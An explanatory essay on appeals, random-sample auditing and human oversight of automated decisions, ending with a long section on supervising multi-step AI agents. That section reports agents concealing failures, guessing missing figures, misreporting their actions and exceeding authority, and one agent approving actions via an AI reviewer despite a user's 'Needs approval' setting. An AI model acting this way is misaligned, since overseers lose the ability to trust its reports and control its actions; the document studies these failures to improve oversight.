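A claimant whose payment stops needs a way to challenge the decision, whether or not claimants helped design the system. Contestation is a challenge that the affected person starts, such as an appeal, while a review is a check that the organisation starts. For example, a caseworker who opens a file because it was in a random sample is reviewing it. If she opens it because the claimant wrote in about a duplicated payslip, the claimant is contesting the decision.

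One case can involve both a challenge by the affected person and a review that they do not have to request. Medicare Advantage plans are private health plans that cover about 33 million people, mostly older Americans, under the public Medicare programme. If such a plan rejects a patient's appeal, the case goes automatically to an independent reviewer, according to *Prior Authorization Metrics Provide New Insights into Insurer Practices, but Gaps Remain* (2026), an analysis by the health policy research organisation KFF. A form that asks claimants for feedback on the service is not contestation, because filling it in cannot change a decision.

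### What an appeal needs

An appeal needs four things to correct a wrong decision:

- Notice: the claimant learns what the office decided, that software contributed, and how and by when she can appeal.
- Reasons: she learns which facts counted against her, so that she can dispute them.
- A fresh decision-maker: someone who took no part in the first decision looks at the case again and has the power to change it.
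- A remedy: if she wins, she gets the payment and, as far as possible, something to make up for the delay.

A claimant who is told only that her claim is "high risk" has no specific fact to dispute. If the letter says that she earned £2,400 in March, she can see that the software has recorded twice her actual income and send in her payslip.

An appeal to a new decision-maker does little good if that person must apply the same bad rule. *Some Medicare Advantage Organization Denials of Prior Authorization Requests Raise Concerns* (2022), a report by the US health department's Office of Inspector General, describes an insurer that refused a walker to a 76-year-old with post-polio syndrome. The insurer's rule allowed one walking aid every five years, and the patient already had a cane. Medicare's rules contained no such limit. Someone hearing an appeal in that case would need the power to set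 aside the insurer's rule.

A remedy can also come too late. Another insurer in the report took five weeks to reverse its refusal of a CT scan for a patient with cancer, although the original request contained enough evidence. Similarly, back payment does not help a benefits claimant much if she has already lost her flat.

Even a good appeals process reaches only the people who use it. Green (2022) argues in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* that a right to human review puts the burden of seeking it on people after a decision has harmed them, and that many lack the knowledge and means to do so.

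### Appeals against American health insurers

Medicare Advantage insurers require doctors to get approval, called prior authorisation, before providing many treatments. Some insurers use AI to review these requests. In 2024 the insurers fully or partly denied 4.1 million of nearly 53 million requests, according to KFF's *Medicare Advantage Insurers Made Nearly 53 Million Prior Authorization Determinations in 2024* (2026). Patients or their doctors appealed 11.5% of the denials, and the insurers fully or partly overturned 80.7% of the denials that were appealed. The published totals do not show which denials involved AI.

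It is tempting to conclude that about 80% of all denials were wrong, but the figures don't support this. The share of denials that insurers overturned is

11.5% × 80.7% = 9.3%.

The appeal figures are compatible with anywhere from 9.3% to 97.8% of denials being wrong. The share is 9.3% if every reversal corrected a mistake and all the other denials were right, and 97.8% if every denial that nobody appealed was also wrong.

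People who appeal are a self-selected group. A doctor is more likely to appeal when the evidence is strong, which raises the reversal rate, but some patients with strong cases may be too ill to appeal or may not know they can. A reversal doesn't prove that the first decision was careless, since the original request may have lacked a document the doctor sent later.

Reversal rates also depend on the insurer and the type of care. In 2024 they ranged from 51.0% at Kaiser to 95.5% at Centene. The HHS Office of Inspector General's *Medicare Advantage Organizations Overturned Nearly All Appealed Prior Authorization Denials* (June 2026) found that insurers overturned 95% of appealed denials of admission to skilled nursing facilities, which care for people recovering after a hospital stay. The rate was 43% for inpatient rehabilitation and 36% for long-term care hospitals, according to a summary of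 the office's findings by ASHE, a society for health care engineers.

KFF also collected 2025 figures from the largest insurers, which overturned 67% of appealed denials in Medicare Advantage, 47% in Medicaid managed care (for people on low incomes) and 43% in the federal insurance marketplace. The Medicare Advantage figure covers only non-urgent requests and fewer companies than the 2024 figure, so it does not show that these insurers have become less willing to reverse their denials. The rate may be higher in Medicare Advantage partly because appeals that insurers reject there automatically go to independent review, which gives insurers a reason to examine them carefully first.

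In 2019, patients or doctors appealed 7.5% of denials, and insurers overturned more than 80% of the denials appealed. The watchdog audited a random sample of denials that 15 large insurers issued in one week of June that year, and estimated that 13% of the denied requests met Medicare's coverage rules. Applying the reversal rate to all denials would have overestimated the share that met those rules about sixfold.

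In the audit, however, only 3% of denials were both wrong by this standard and reversed within three months, so about three in four wrong denials were still in place at that point. A high reversal rate can therefore make an insurer seem wrong more often than it is, even when appeals correct only a small part of its mistakes.

The watchdog said that the 95% reversal rate for appealed nursing facility denials raised concerns about the denials that nobody appealed. The concern is reasonable, but patients and doctors appealed only 18% of these denials, so the true share of wrong denials could be anywhere from 17% to 99%. Determining that share would require another random audit.

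### Auditing by random sample

Suppose auditors at the benefits office examine 300 randomly chosen decisions and find no errors. The true error rate, *p*, may still be above zero. The chance that all 300 decisions are correct is

(1 − *p*)³⁰⁰.

If the error rate is 1%, the chance of finding no errors in 300 randomly chosen decisions is 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 5%. Auditors who find none can therefore say with 95% confidence that the error rate is below about 1%. More generally, if they find no errors in *n* decisions, they can say with the same confidence that the rate is below about 3/*n*, as long as *n* is fairly large.

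The audit provides much weaker evidence about small groups. If 5% of claimants are self-employed, the sample will contain only about 15 of them. If all 15 decisions are correct, the auditors can conclude with 95% confidence only that the error rate for self-employed claimants is below about 18%, since 0.82¹⁵ is about 5%. If the system were wrong about one in ten of them, the auditors would have about a one-in-five chance of finding no errors among the 15.

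To bring the limit for self-employed claimants down to 1%, the auditors need 300 of their files. A simple random sample would have to contain about 6,000 files to include that many. In stratified sampling, the auditors instead divide the decisions into groups and draw a separate random sample from each:

| Design | Self-employed files | Upper limit for the self-employed | Other files | Upper limit for others |
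|---|---|---|---|---|
| 300 at random | about 15 | 18% | about 285 | 1% |
| 150 from each group | 150 | 2% | 150 | 2% |
| 300 from each group | 300 | 1% | 300 | 1% |

All these limits assume that the auditors find no errors. The second design takes no more work than the first. It gives somewhat less precise results for most claimants but far more information about the self-employed.

The auditors must then weight the results. Suppose they take 300 files from each group and find six errors among the self-employed (2%) and three among the others (1%). The overall error rate is

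5% × 2% + 95% × 1% = 1.05%.

Dividing nine errors by 600 files gives 1.5%, but this may not match the error rate among all claimants, because self-employed people make up half the sample and only a twentieth of claimants.

The American watchdog stratified its sample by insurer, drawing 50 prior authorisation denials from the two insurers with the most denials, 80 from four medium-sized ones and 120 from nine smaller ones. Each sampled case represented about 104 denials at the top two insurers and about 21 at the smallest. Because so few cases came from the biggest insurers, a rough calculation suggests the estimate of 13% could be about five percentage points too high or too low.

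Experts on Medicare's rules checked each file, and a doctor judged whether the treatment was medically necessary when that was relevant. If the doctor thought the treatment was necessary, or was unsure, a panel of three doctors discussed the case. If the doctor was confident that it was unnecessary, the denial counted as correct without a second opinion, which probably made the estimate somewhat favourable to insurers. The audit covered only denials, so it could not identify treatments that insurers had wrongly approved.

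Other judgements in the audit were open to dispute because official guidance did not make clear whether insurers could use their own clinical criteria, such as requiring an X-ray before a CT scan. Many of the denials were based on such criteria. Since 2024, a federal rule has required insurers to follow the same criteria as traditional Medicare.

An audit can also reveal a fault that affects many people. One insurer's software was supposed to send certain claims to staff for checking but didn't. The insurer noticed only when the watchdog asked for the file on a clinic's $108 claim, and then reported that the fault might have affected 163 other claims. If the clinic had only appealed, the insurer might have paid the $108 without fixing the software.

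### Auditing the reviewers

The 1% figure also assumes that the auditors recognise every error. If they catch only 69% of errors, like the caseworker in the earlier examples, finding none in 300 files puts the true rate below about 1.4%. An office therefore also has to check how many errors its auditors miss.

In May 2026 the European Data Protection Supervisor published a list of measures for EU institutions, EDPS's *Checklist on human intervention on automated decision-making (ADM)*. Several of them test the reviewers:

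- Staff periodically decide cases without the system.
- Managers plant errors, where this can harm nobody, and record how accurately and quickly staff respond.
- At least two people independently check decisions with legal effects or a high impact, and the office records how often they disagree.
- The office logs and analyses every override.
- Independent auditors examine the work of the reviewers as well as the software.

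The EDPS also suggests limiting workload and giving staff the authority to halt the whole system without fear of reprisal. The checklist is for self-assessment and does not certify legal compliance. It also sets few standards, so an office could tick the box for planted errors even if its staff missed most of them.

Two of the suggested measures need care. The checklist includes override frequency as a possible performance indicator, but if a manager sets a target for overrides, staff may override decisions at random to meet it. The checklist also gives 10% as an example of how many decision logs to sample, but the precision of an estimated error rate depends more on the number of files sampled than on the percentage. In an office with 200 decisions, 10% is 20 files, and even if all 20 are correct, the error rate could still be about 13%. In an office with 100,000 decisions, 10% is 10,000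 files, far more than the office needs to estimate its overall error rate.

A second reviewer helps only under the right decision rule. Suppose each caseworker overturns 69% of wrong flags and 31% of right ones, and their mistakes are independent. These are the results for the original 1,000 flags, of which 600 are wrong:

| Rule | Wrong flags left standing | Right flags overturned | Total errors |
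|---|---|---|---|
| One caseworker decides | 186 | 124 | 310 |
| Either of two can overturn | 58 | 210 | 268 |
| Both must agree to overturn | 314 | 38 | 352 |
| A third decides if two disagree | 137 | 91 | 228 |

If two caseworkers must agree to overturn a flag, the office pays for twice the work and makes more errors. Adding a third caseworker reduces errors by about a quarter, but each flag then needs 2.4 reviews on average. The reduction is smaller if the second caseworker sees what the first decided, or if all three work from the same mistaken instructions.

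The EDPS adds that an organisation should not put a system into use if it needs frequent human intervention to avoid harm. If reviewers have to overturn 600 of 1,000 flags, the organisation should probably repair or withdraw the software before hiring more reviewers.

### Green's argument for institutional approval

Green takes this thought further. He examined 41 laws, guidance documents and manuals on human oversight of government algorithms. Twenty restricted "solely" automated decisions, 14 emphasised human discretion and seven required "meaningful" human input. By human oversight he means only a person's judgement about a particular output, so his criticism does not cover audits or citizens' panels. His argument runs as follows:

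1. Governments use algorithms in important decisions on the understanding that human oversight will prevent harm.
2. People cannot reliably provide the oversight that these policies ask for.
3. The policies therefore leave the harms in place while making flawed algorithms seem safe to use.
4. They also move blame from the officials and companies responsible for an algorithm to the staff who operate it.
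5. Agencies should therefore have to justify an algorithm with evidence, and win public approval, before they use it.

Green supports the second premise with the research on automation bias, harmful overrides and unhelpful explanations. He also notes that London police officers vastly overestimated how often a live facial recognition system's matches were correct.

Green's main example for the third is *State v. Loomis*. In 2016 the Wisconsin Supreme Court allowed judges to consider COMPAS, a score for the risk of reoffending, when sentencing, as long as they kept their discretion. It upheld Loomis's sentence because the trial court would have imposed the same one without the score. Green finds this contradictory because there is no reason to use a score that cannot change a sentence, and if the score can change one, the court's worries about errors and due process remain.

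For the fourth, he describes the wrongful arrest of a Black man in Detroit after a false facial recognition match. The police chief blamed sloppy investigators, although he had said the system was wrong 96% of the time. The companies behind the technology also blamed the operators.

Under Green's proposal, an agency would first ask whether the use is unacceptable in principle, as he believes police facial recognition is. If not, it would consider how much the decision depends on individual discretion and how trustworthy the algorithm is:

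| | Little need for discretion | Great need for discretion |
|---|---|---|
| Less trustworthy algorithm | Mainly or only people, with the algorithm where research shows a benefit | Only people |
| More trustworthy algorithm | Mainly or only the algorithm | Mainly or only people, with the algorithm where research shows a benefit |

A benefits office might place a search for duplicated payslips in the bottom left cell. Deciding whether a claimant who reported income late had a good excuse belongs on the right.

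Under Green's proposal, an agency that wants people to work with an algorithm would test the combination in a laboratory, first with members of the public and then with practitioners. It would publish the evidence and a monitoring plan, and wait for approval. His model for local government is Cambridge, Massachusetts, where city departments must publish a report and get the council's permission before they use surveillance technology. For state and federal agencies, he suggests a formal period of public comment.

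### Objections and replies

The second premise is too sweeping if it means that people never oversee algorithms well. Social workers in Allegheny County were less likely to follow faulty scores than correct ones, as Green mentions, and the later Colorado trial found less hospital harm among children whose teams saw a score. But his conclusion requires only the weaker premise that nobody should assume oversight works until someone has tested it, which the evidence supports well. This premise also leaves more room for human oversight in his proposal, since an agency can keep reviewers who pass the test.

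Green accepts that better training and screens would probably help, but he doubts they would solve the problem, citing Bainbridge's argument that overseers have an impossible task. That argument is weaker where reviewers can check the documents themselves, as in the benefits office. His stronger argument is that even perfect reviewers cannot fix a system whose purpose is unjust. The claimants' council in Amsterdam made a similar point when it objected to scoring every welfare applicant to catch a small amount of fraud.

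Laboratory tests may be misleading because reviewers could do better or worse at work. Test participants cannot telephone a claimant, but they also don't face a queue of 1,000 files or a hostile manager. Green would also require monitoring after adoption. An elected council could go further and approve only a randomised pilot with an end date, so that the agency would have to return with results from real cases.

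Public approval may not protect benefit claimants, because they are a minority and voters may willingly approve a harsh system. Green's ban on unacceptable uses is meant to come before any vote, but claimants may also have little influence over what is banned. Courts and individual appeals would still be necessary after a council had approved a system.

Requiring approval can also delay a system that would improve on current practice. Green replies that an agency that rejects an algorithm can reform its decisions in other ways. Such reform is possible but not certain, so the comparison presented to the public should include the errors that staff already make.

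### Moral crumple zones

Green's fourth premise draws on an idea from Madeleine Clare Elish's *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019). A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver. Elish argues that a human operator can similarly absorb the blame for an accident, protecting the technology's reputation, even though the operator had limited control over the technology.

Her examples include the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in 1979. A valve stuck open and cooling water drained away, but the control room had no direct gauge of the water level. The operators thought there was too much water and shut off the emergency pumps. Newspapers blamed human error and gave less attention to the badly designed control room and the managers who had ignored earlier faults.

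In 2018 a self-driving Uber test car killed a pedestrian in Arizona. The software had failed to recognise her, and the car's built-in automatic braking was disabled while the software was running. Within days, the local police chief said that Uber was probably not at fault and did not rule out charges against the safety driver.

Elish argues that people focus on the person nearest to an accident and look no further. A few well-known accidents show that this happens, but not how often. She does not claim that operators are blameless. The Three Mile Island operators did make the accident worse, and the safety driver may have been looking at her phone.

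She also gives the counterexample of the Therac-25, a radiation therapy machine that gave several patients massive overdoses in the 1980s. The blame fell on its manufacturer. The technicians had no way to see the fault, and investigators had worked for months before the accidents became widely known. This suggests that organisations should find the cause before they name a culprit. The EDPS checklist similarly calls for a root cause analysis after a failure.

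### Distrust and relationships

The legal scholar Johann Laux, who also co-wrote the earlier test based on gates and switches, accepts Green's view that the answer lies in the design of institutions. He borrows from a theory that democracies earn trust by building in distrust, for example through elections and independent courts. He applies this to human overseers, who may lack competence or have bad incentives, and proposes six principles:

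- Justification: an organisation shows that its overseers can do the job.
- Periodical mandates: auditors rotate, so that they don't depend on pleasing one client.
- Collective decisions: several people decide together.
- Limited competence of institutions: no oversight body has unchecked power.
- Justiciability and accountability: people can appeal or go to court.
- Transparency: the public can see how oversight works and how well it performs.

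The principles can conflict. If a benefits office changes auditors every two years, they are less likely to become too friendly with its managers, but the office loses people who know where its errors occur. Laux suggests combining rotation with a minimum level of experience. He also doubts that combining the views of only two overseers improves a judgement. The table of decision rules supports this doubt, since the biggest gain came from adding a third caseworker.

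Laux largely agrees with Green about testing overseers, with one reservation. People readily agree that fewer injuries are better, but they disagree about what makes a decision fair. A report that uses a number to show that reviewers "protect fundamental rights" may obscure that disagreement.

In *Humans-around-the-loop*, Isabella Banks (2026) argues that expertise develops through contact with others, so good oversight depends on the relationships that a system's users have with one another, with its developers and with the people it affects. She worries that confident outputs will discourage professionals from asking colleagues for advice, and that flattering outputs will make them less able to handle disagreement.

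Green and Laux mostly leave out discussion among caseworkers. An office could win public approval, rotate its auditors and publish its error rates while its caseworkers never discuss a difficult claim. But mistakes can also spread between close colleagues, so caseworkers should probably decide claims separately and discuss them afterwards.

Banks offers a theory in a short essay but does not test it. An office could test it by randomly assigning some caseworkers to weekly meetings with colleagues and developers, then comparing how many planted errors those caseworkers and the others catch.

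## Supervising AI agents that act in many steps

A caseworker who reviews a flagged claim checks one output, which she can compare with the documents behind it. An AI agent is software that uses a language model to plan a task and carry it out through other programs, so whoever supervises it has to check a series of actions. An agent told to check a benefits claim might download the payslips, look up the employer, recalculate the income, write to the claimant and hold the payment. The record could run to dozens of pages, and the caseworker may read only the summary at the end.

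In *The Oversight Fallacy*, Passi and Singh (2026) point out that people who use an agent delegate discretion as well as labour, because the agent works out how to pursue the goal. They call the distance between the request, the plan and the actions the "goal-plan-execution gap". For example, the office's instruction doesn't settle whether the agent may contact the employer. If the agent plans to use the March payslip but cannot find it, it may estimate the figure instead.

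Errors also add up over many steps. If the agent takes 40 actions per claim, and each has a 99% chance of being right, the agent will get all 40 right on only about two claims in three, unless it corrects some of its own mistakes.

### Four ways to supervise an agent

Suppose the agent handles 50 claims a day, one at a time, and takes six minutes for each. The caseworker could supervise it in four ways:

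| Method | Her time per day | What she can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Approve each action | 8 h 20 min (15 seconds for each of 2,000 actions) | Steps that are harmless singly but harmful together |
| Approve each plan | 1 h 40 min (2 minutes per claim) | Departures from the plan, and problems that arise later |
| Watch and interrupt | 5 h (the agent's whole running time) | Actions too quick to stop, and errors that look like normal work |
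| Check the finished result | 4 h 10 min (5 minutes per claim) | Harm already done, and plausible answers based on a guess |

She could also combine the methods by approving each plan and then only the two actions per claim that are hardest to undo, such as writing to the claimant and holding the payment. She would then have 100 actions to approve instead of 2,000. If she spent a minute on each action, approving the plans and actions would take 3 hours 20 minutes in total.

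Few actions may need such care. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) analysed nearly a million actions by agents built on the AI company's models and found that only 0.8% appeared irreversible. The company's own model, Claude, classified the actions, and almost half of them were in software engineering. An agent that writes to claimants and stops payments would probably take a higher share of irreversible actions.

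### Approving actions and plans

Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, long asked users by default to approve each command or file change. Users approve 97% of these requests, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). Like the agreement rates of human reviewers, this figure alone does not prove that users are careless, since most of the commands are presumably safe.

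Anthropic got better evidence by having 1,053 paid testers do coding work in a test environment and replacing one approval request in each session with a clearly dangerous command, which never ran. Only 143 testers (13.6%) refused it. Testers refused about 17% of the dangerous commands that appeared early in a session but about 5% of those that appeared after 50 or more requests. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* calls this loss of attention "approval fatigue."

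The testers were not working on their own projects, so they had less reason to be careful than real users. Those who reached 50 requests may also have differed from the others. Anthropic had a commercial interest in the result, because it was about to replace manual approval with its own automated check. But developers on real projects would have to be several times more careful than the testers for their approval to be a dependable safeguard.

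People seem to read plans more critically than requests to approve an action. Claude Code users reject 39% of plans, compared with 3% of those requests. This may be partly because a plan gives them more to disagree with, including matters of taste.

*Comparing Human Oversight Strategies for Computer-Use Agents* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) compared four ways of supervising an agent that operates websites, in a study with 48 participants. Agents took fewer problematic actions under the plan-based strategies, but participants were not correspondingly better at stopping a problematic action once they could see it. Approving a plan therefore seems to help mainly by preventing problematic actions. Users still need to stay involved after approving a plan, since an earlier experiment summarised in *Delegating or Doing?* (2026) found that agents were useful when the plan was good and users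 also took part in carrying it out.

### Watching and interrupting

Most of the 17 experienced developers interviewed for Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu's *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (2026) rarely watched their agents work. They set limits beforehand, planned the task with the agent and reviewed the code afterwards. The researchers suspect that watching seemed unnecessary because the developers gave agents small tasks that finished quickly. When developers noticed trouble during a run, it was often because the agent was taking unusually long. Some found that correcting an agent halfway through did not fix the problem, so they stopped it and started again.

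The interviews took place in July and August 2025, and 12 of the 17 developers worked for the same company as the researchers, Microsoft. Usage data cover far more people but reveal less about their reasons. Anthropic compared Claude Code users with different amounts of experience:

| | New users | Experienced users |
|---|---|---|
| Sessions with every action approved automatically | about 20% | over 40% |
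| Turns that the user interrupts | 5% | about 9% |

A turn is a stretch of work that lasts until the agent stops, typically about 45 seconds. The 40% figure is for users with about 750 sessions. Anthropic concludes that experienced users move from approving actions to monitoring the work and stepping in when necessary. This is plausible, but an interruption doesn't always mean that someone caught an error. Users gave missing information or corrections in 32% of interruptions, while in 17% the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much. In another 7%, users had already received enough help.

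*SWE-chat* (2026), an analysis of real coding sessions, provides a check on the company's figures. Users interrupted between 3.5% and 5.2% of turns, but objected to the result or asked for corrections after about 46% of their prompts. Users therefore made most of their corrections after the agent had finished, too late to prevent an irreversible action.

The two analyses differ on how often the agent asks for clarification. Anthropic reports that, as tasks become more complex, Claude Code asks more often than users interrupt it. In *SWE-chat*, the agent asked in only about 3% of turns, less often than users interrupted it. An office should not assume that an agent will ask whenever an instruction is unclear.

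### Checking the finished result

In *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight*, Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues (2026) examined how people check a web agent's work. They ran three studies, each with 12 employees of a large technology company. In the first, participants asked the agent how much a family would save by buying annual passes to an aquarium. Ten of the 12 completed attempts gave a wrong answer. The most common fault, in six cases, was that the agent could not find the child's price and estimated it. Three of those participants noticed, but none of them worked out the right answer.

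In the second study, participants judged finished answers with the help of different summaries. They judged only 39% of the wrong answers correctly when they saw a flowchart of the agent's steps, compared with 65% when they saw a list of the task's requirements and the agent's assumptions. The comparison is rough because the tasks differed between summaries, but it is consistent with participants' explanations. They often accepted a wrong answer because the steps looked reasonable.

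The researchers then built a new display around requirements and assumptions. Participants found errors faster with it (*g* = −0.65 for time), but their accuracy hardly changed (*g* = 0.18), and those who missed an error were more confident that the agent was right (*g* = 0.85). These figures are imprecise because the study had only 12 participants. An office that adopted such a display to speed up reviews could still miss about as many errors as before.

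Programmers can run tests on finished code, and several participants in Dhanorkar and colleagues' study treated passing tests as proof that the code was correct. That is reasonable only if the tests cover everything that matters. Others read every line when the agent changed an existing product, but checked less closely when it built a prototype. Developers also had to review the code again after each correction, because the agent might have changed something else too.

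### Depending on the agent's own report

In the first web-agent study, one participant ordered a pizza and two side dishes. The agent logged that it had put three items in the basket, and the participant believed this, but the browser showed only two. The participant could have found the error by looking at the basket. An omission is harder to notice because nothing on the page prompts a reviewer to look for it.

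*AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) cites research showing that agents can conceal failures, for example by giving unsupported results. In the benefits office, an agent might similarly summarize a claimant's income without mentioning that a payslip was missing. The caseworker might have the time, authority and motivation to correct the figure but lack epistemic access, one of the four conditions for effective oversight.

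Experienced users also rate the most severe agent failures as the hardest to notice. Mittal, Neville and colleagues (2026), in *Babysitting AI Agents*, used 163,487 Reddit posts to list 23 kinds of failure, including agents that exceed their authority or misreport what they have done. They then asked 73 experienced users to rate how severe the failures were and how hard they were to notice. The ratings are opinions, and the study did not test whether participants could spot the failures.

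The office can rely less on the agent's summary if the surrounding software records each action and each failed request. The caseworker could then see "March payslip: not found" even if the agent had left it out of the summary. The summary should also link every figure to its source and mark estimates as estimates.

### Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi's argument

Mitchell and colleagues argue that the way companies build and use agents undermines the oversight they rely on. The argument has four premises and a conclusion:

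1. Agents make errors that testing beforehand and reviewing outputs cannot reliably catch, so people need to supervise them while they work.
2. Current designs make this very hard. Users must do their own job, judge risks and approve actions, using a record that is too long and grows too fast.
3. Long use of AI erodes the attention, critical thinking and expertise that supervision requires.
4. If developers treat a tired user's approval as a sign of success, training may favour agents whose plans are easy to approve.
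5. Developers and organisations should therefore give overseers' needs the same priority as the agents' capabilities.

#### Testing the premises

The aquarium task supports the first premise, since people missed errors in finished work even when they had the full record. But people don't have to supervise the agent continuously while it works. If most actions are reversible, they can focus on the few that aren't and check the rest afterwards.

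There is good evidence for the second premise. Besides the testers' 13.6%, *How Agents Ask for Permission* (2026) found a more basic design fault when it examined five commercial agents in May and June 2026. Even when the user had selected "Needs approval", Claude sometimes had an AI reviewer approve an action, such as creating a draft email, without telling the user. However, some products are easier to supervise than others. *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (2026) found that for 5 of 30 agents, users could not easily intervene before the agent finished. The new display for the web agent made people faster but not more accurate, which suggests that some of the difficulty comes from the task itself and would remain with a better design.

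The third premise is the weakest. Mitchell and colleagues draw largely on other uses of AI, such as essay writing, and none of the evidence tracks people over months of overseeing agents to see whether they get worse at it. The colonoscopy studies disagree about doctors' skill after a period of working with AI. The testers' decline from 17% to 5% happened within a session, so they may have lost attention that a night's sleep would restore. Developers told Dhanorkar and colleagues that code they had not written was harder to understand, but that is also true of code written by a colleague.

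In a survey of 21 experienced users for *Hedwig* (2026), 12 named the erosion of their understanding of their own code as a leading concern. Exposure is high, since Anthropic reports that Claude Code users average 20 hours a week with the tool. Researchers could measure this erosion by asking developers to find planted faults without an agent, repeating the test after six months, and comparing the results with those of colleagues who had used agents less.

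Mitchell and colleagues present the fourth premise as a possibility. They do not show that approvals from tired users have made a deployed agent worse, but the premise fits the evidence that models can learn to please the people who rate them.

The conclusion doesn't depend on the third or fourth premise. If people refuse only one dangerous command in twenty after 50 requests, the design needs to change whether or not their skills recover overnight. But the evidence does not fully support the slogan "oversight degrades the overseer".

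#### The proposed remedies

Mitchell and colleagues propose six groups of remedies, for developers and for the organisations that use agents:

| Group | Examples |
|---|---|
| Strategic friction | Users record their own view first, or verify a risky step before it goes ahead |
| Decision design | The agent has limits on what it may do alone, and users review related actions together |
| Behavioural monitoring | Managers plant errors, and track whether reviews get shorter as tasks get harder |
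| Training and exercises | Users regularly do the work without AI and practise judging its output |
| Workload and scheduling | Overseers take breaks, rotate between tasks and share long shifts |
| Role design | Overseers know the subject, gain nothing from approving, and have no volume targets |

Decision design has the most direct support, from the experiment in which planning was associated with fewer problematic actions. It also fits what users want. Eleven of the 21 developers in the *Hedwig* survey preferred to check in at important milestones. The 203 developers surveyed for *From Delegation to Action Approval* (2026) wanted agents to be reliable, bounded, observable and reversible before giving them more autonomy.

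Other remedies have drawbacks. Mitchell and colleagues acknowledge that behavioural monitoring is a form of workplace surveillance, and that managers could use the data to judge staff. Staff who know that short reviews look bad could leave files open without reading them. Nobody has tested all the remedies together, so an office would do better to introduce one or two changes at a time and measure how many planted errors its reviewers catch.

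#### Will people adapt?

One objection is that people will learn to supervise agents, as they learned how far to trust search engines. Mitchell and colleagues reply that a search engine returns results for the user to judge, while an agent takes actions that the user is expected to authorise. Experienced Claude Code users interrupt more often, which is some evidence that people adapt, but the data do not show whether they interrupt at the right moments.

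Another objection is that better training will make agents safe enough to need little oversight. Mitchell and colleagues reply that nobody has demonstrated this, and that training on users' preferences could reward agents for seeming trustworthy. Passi and Singh add that very reliable agents can be harder to oversee because users become complacent. This complacency is a reason to test overseers, but not to prefer an unreliable agent. Software that checks the agent's actions is a more immediate challenge to human approval.

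### A second AI as reviewer

Anthropic's automated check uses an AI classifier to examine each action and block those that look destructive, irreversible or outside the user's own environment. In the experiment with planted commands, it blocked 89% of them:

| | AI blocked it | AI allowed it | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tester refused it | 137 | 6 | 143 |
| Tester approved it | 800 | 110 | 910 |
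| Total | 937 | 116 | 1,053 |

The testers caught 143 of the dangerous commands (13.6%), the AI caught 937, and together they would have caught 943. If the testers' mistakes had been unrelated to the AI's, they should have caught about 16 of the 116 dangerous commands that the AI allowed. They caught six, and chance is unlikely to explain the difference. Some commands were probably hard for both to recognise.

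Anthropic did not report how often the AI blocked safe commands in this experiment. That rate matters because a check that blocked every command would catch all the dangerous ones but be useless. The company also examined real sessions that its safety systems had flagged. Serious harm that the user had not explicitly requested appeared in 6.3% of the flagged sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of those with the automated check. This agrees with the experiment, but users had chosen their own settings, and an AI model graded the harm.

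Shared errors also matter when people compare two agents. One developer in the interviews gave the same prompt to both and trusted the answer more if they agreed. Suppose two agents each answer 90% of yes-or-no questions correctly:

| Overlap between their errors | How often they agree | How often they are right when they agree |
|---|---|---|
| Only what chance would produce | 82% | 98.8% |
| Half of each agent's errors | 90% | 94.4% |
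| All errors | 100% | 90% |

If two agents make all the same errors, their agreement is no better evidence than one agent's answer. Two agents may make nearly all the same errors if they are built on the same model or read the same faulty summary.

The benefits office could let a second AI screen routine actions and send the caseworker only the doubtful ones. She would have fewer requests to read, and a larger share of them would need her attention. But she would never see the errors that both AIs missed. To make shared errors less likely, the office should give the second AI the original payslips instead of the first agent's summary. It should also have people investigate a random sample of the claims that both passed, without showing them either AI's conclusion.
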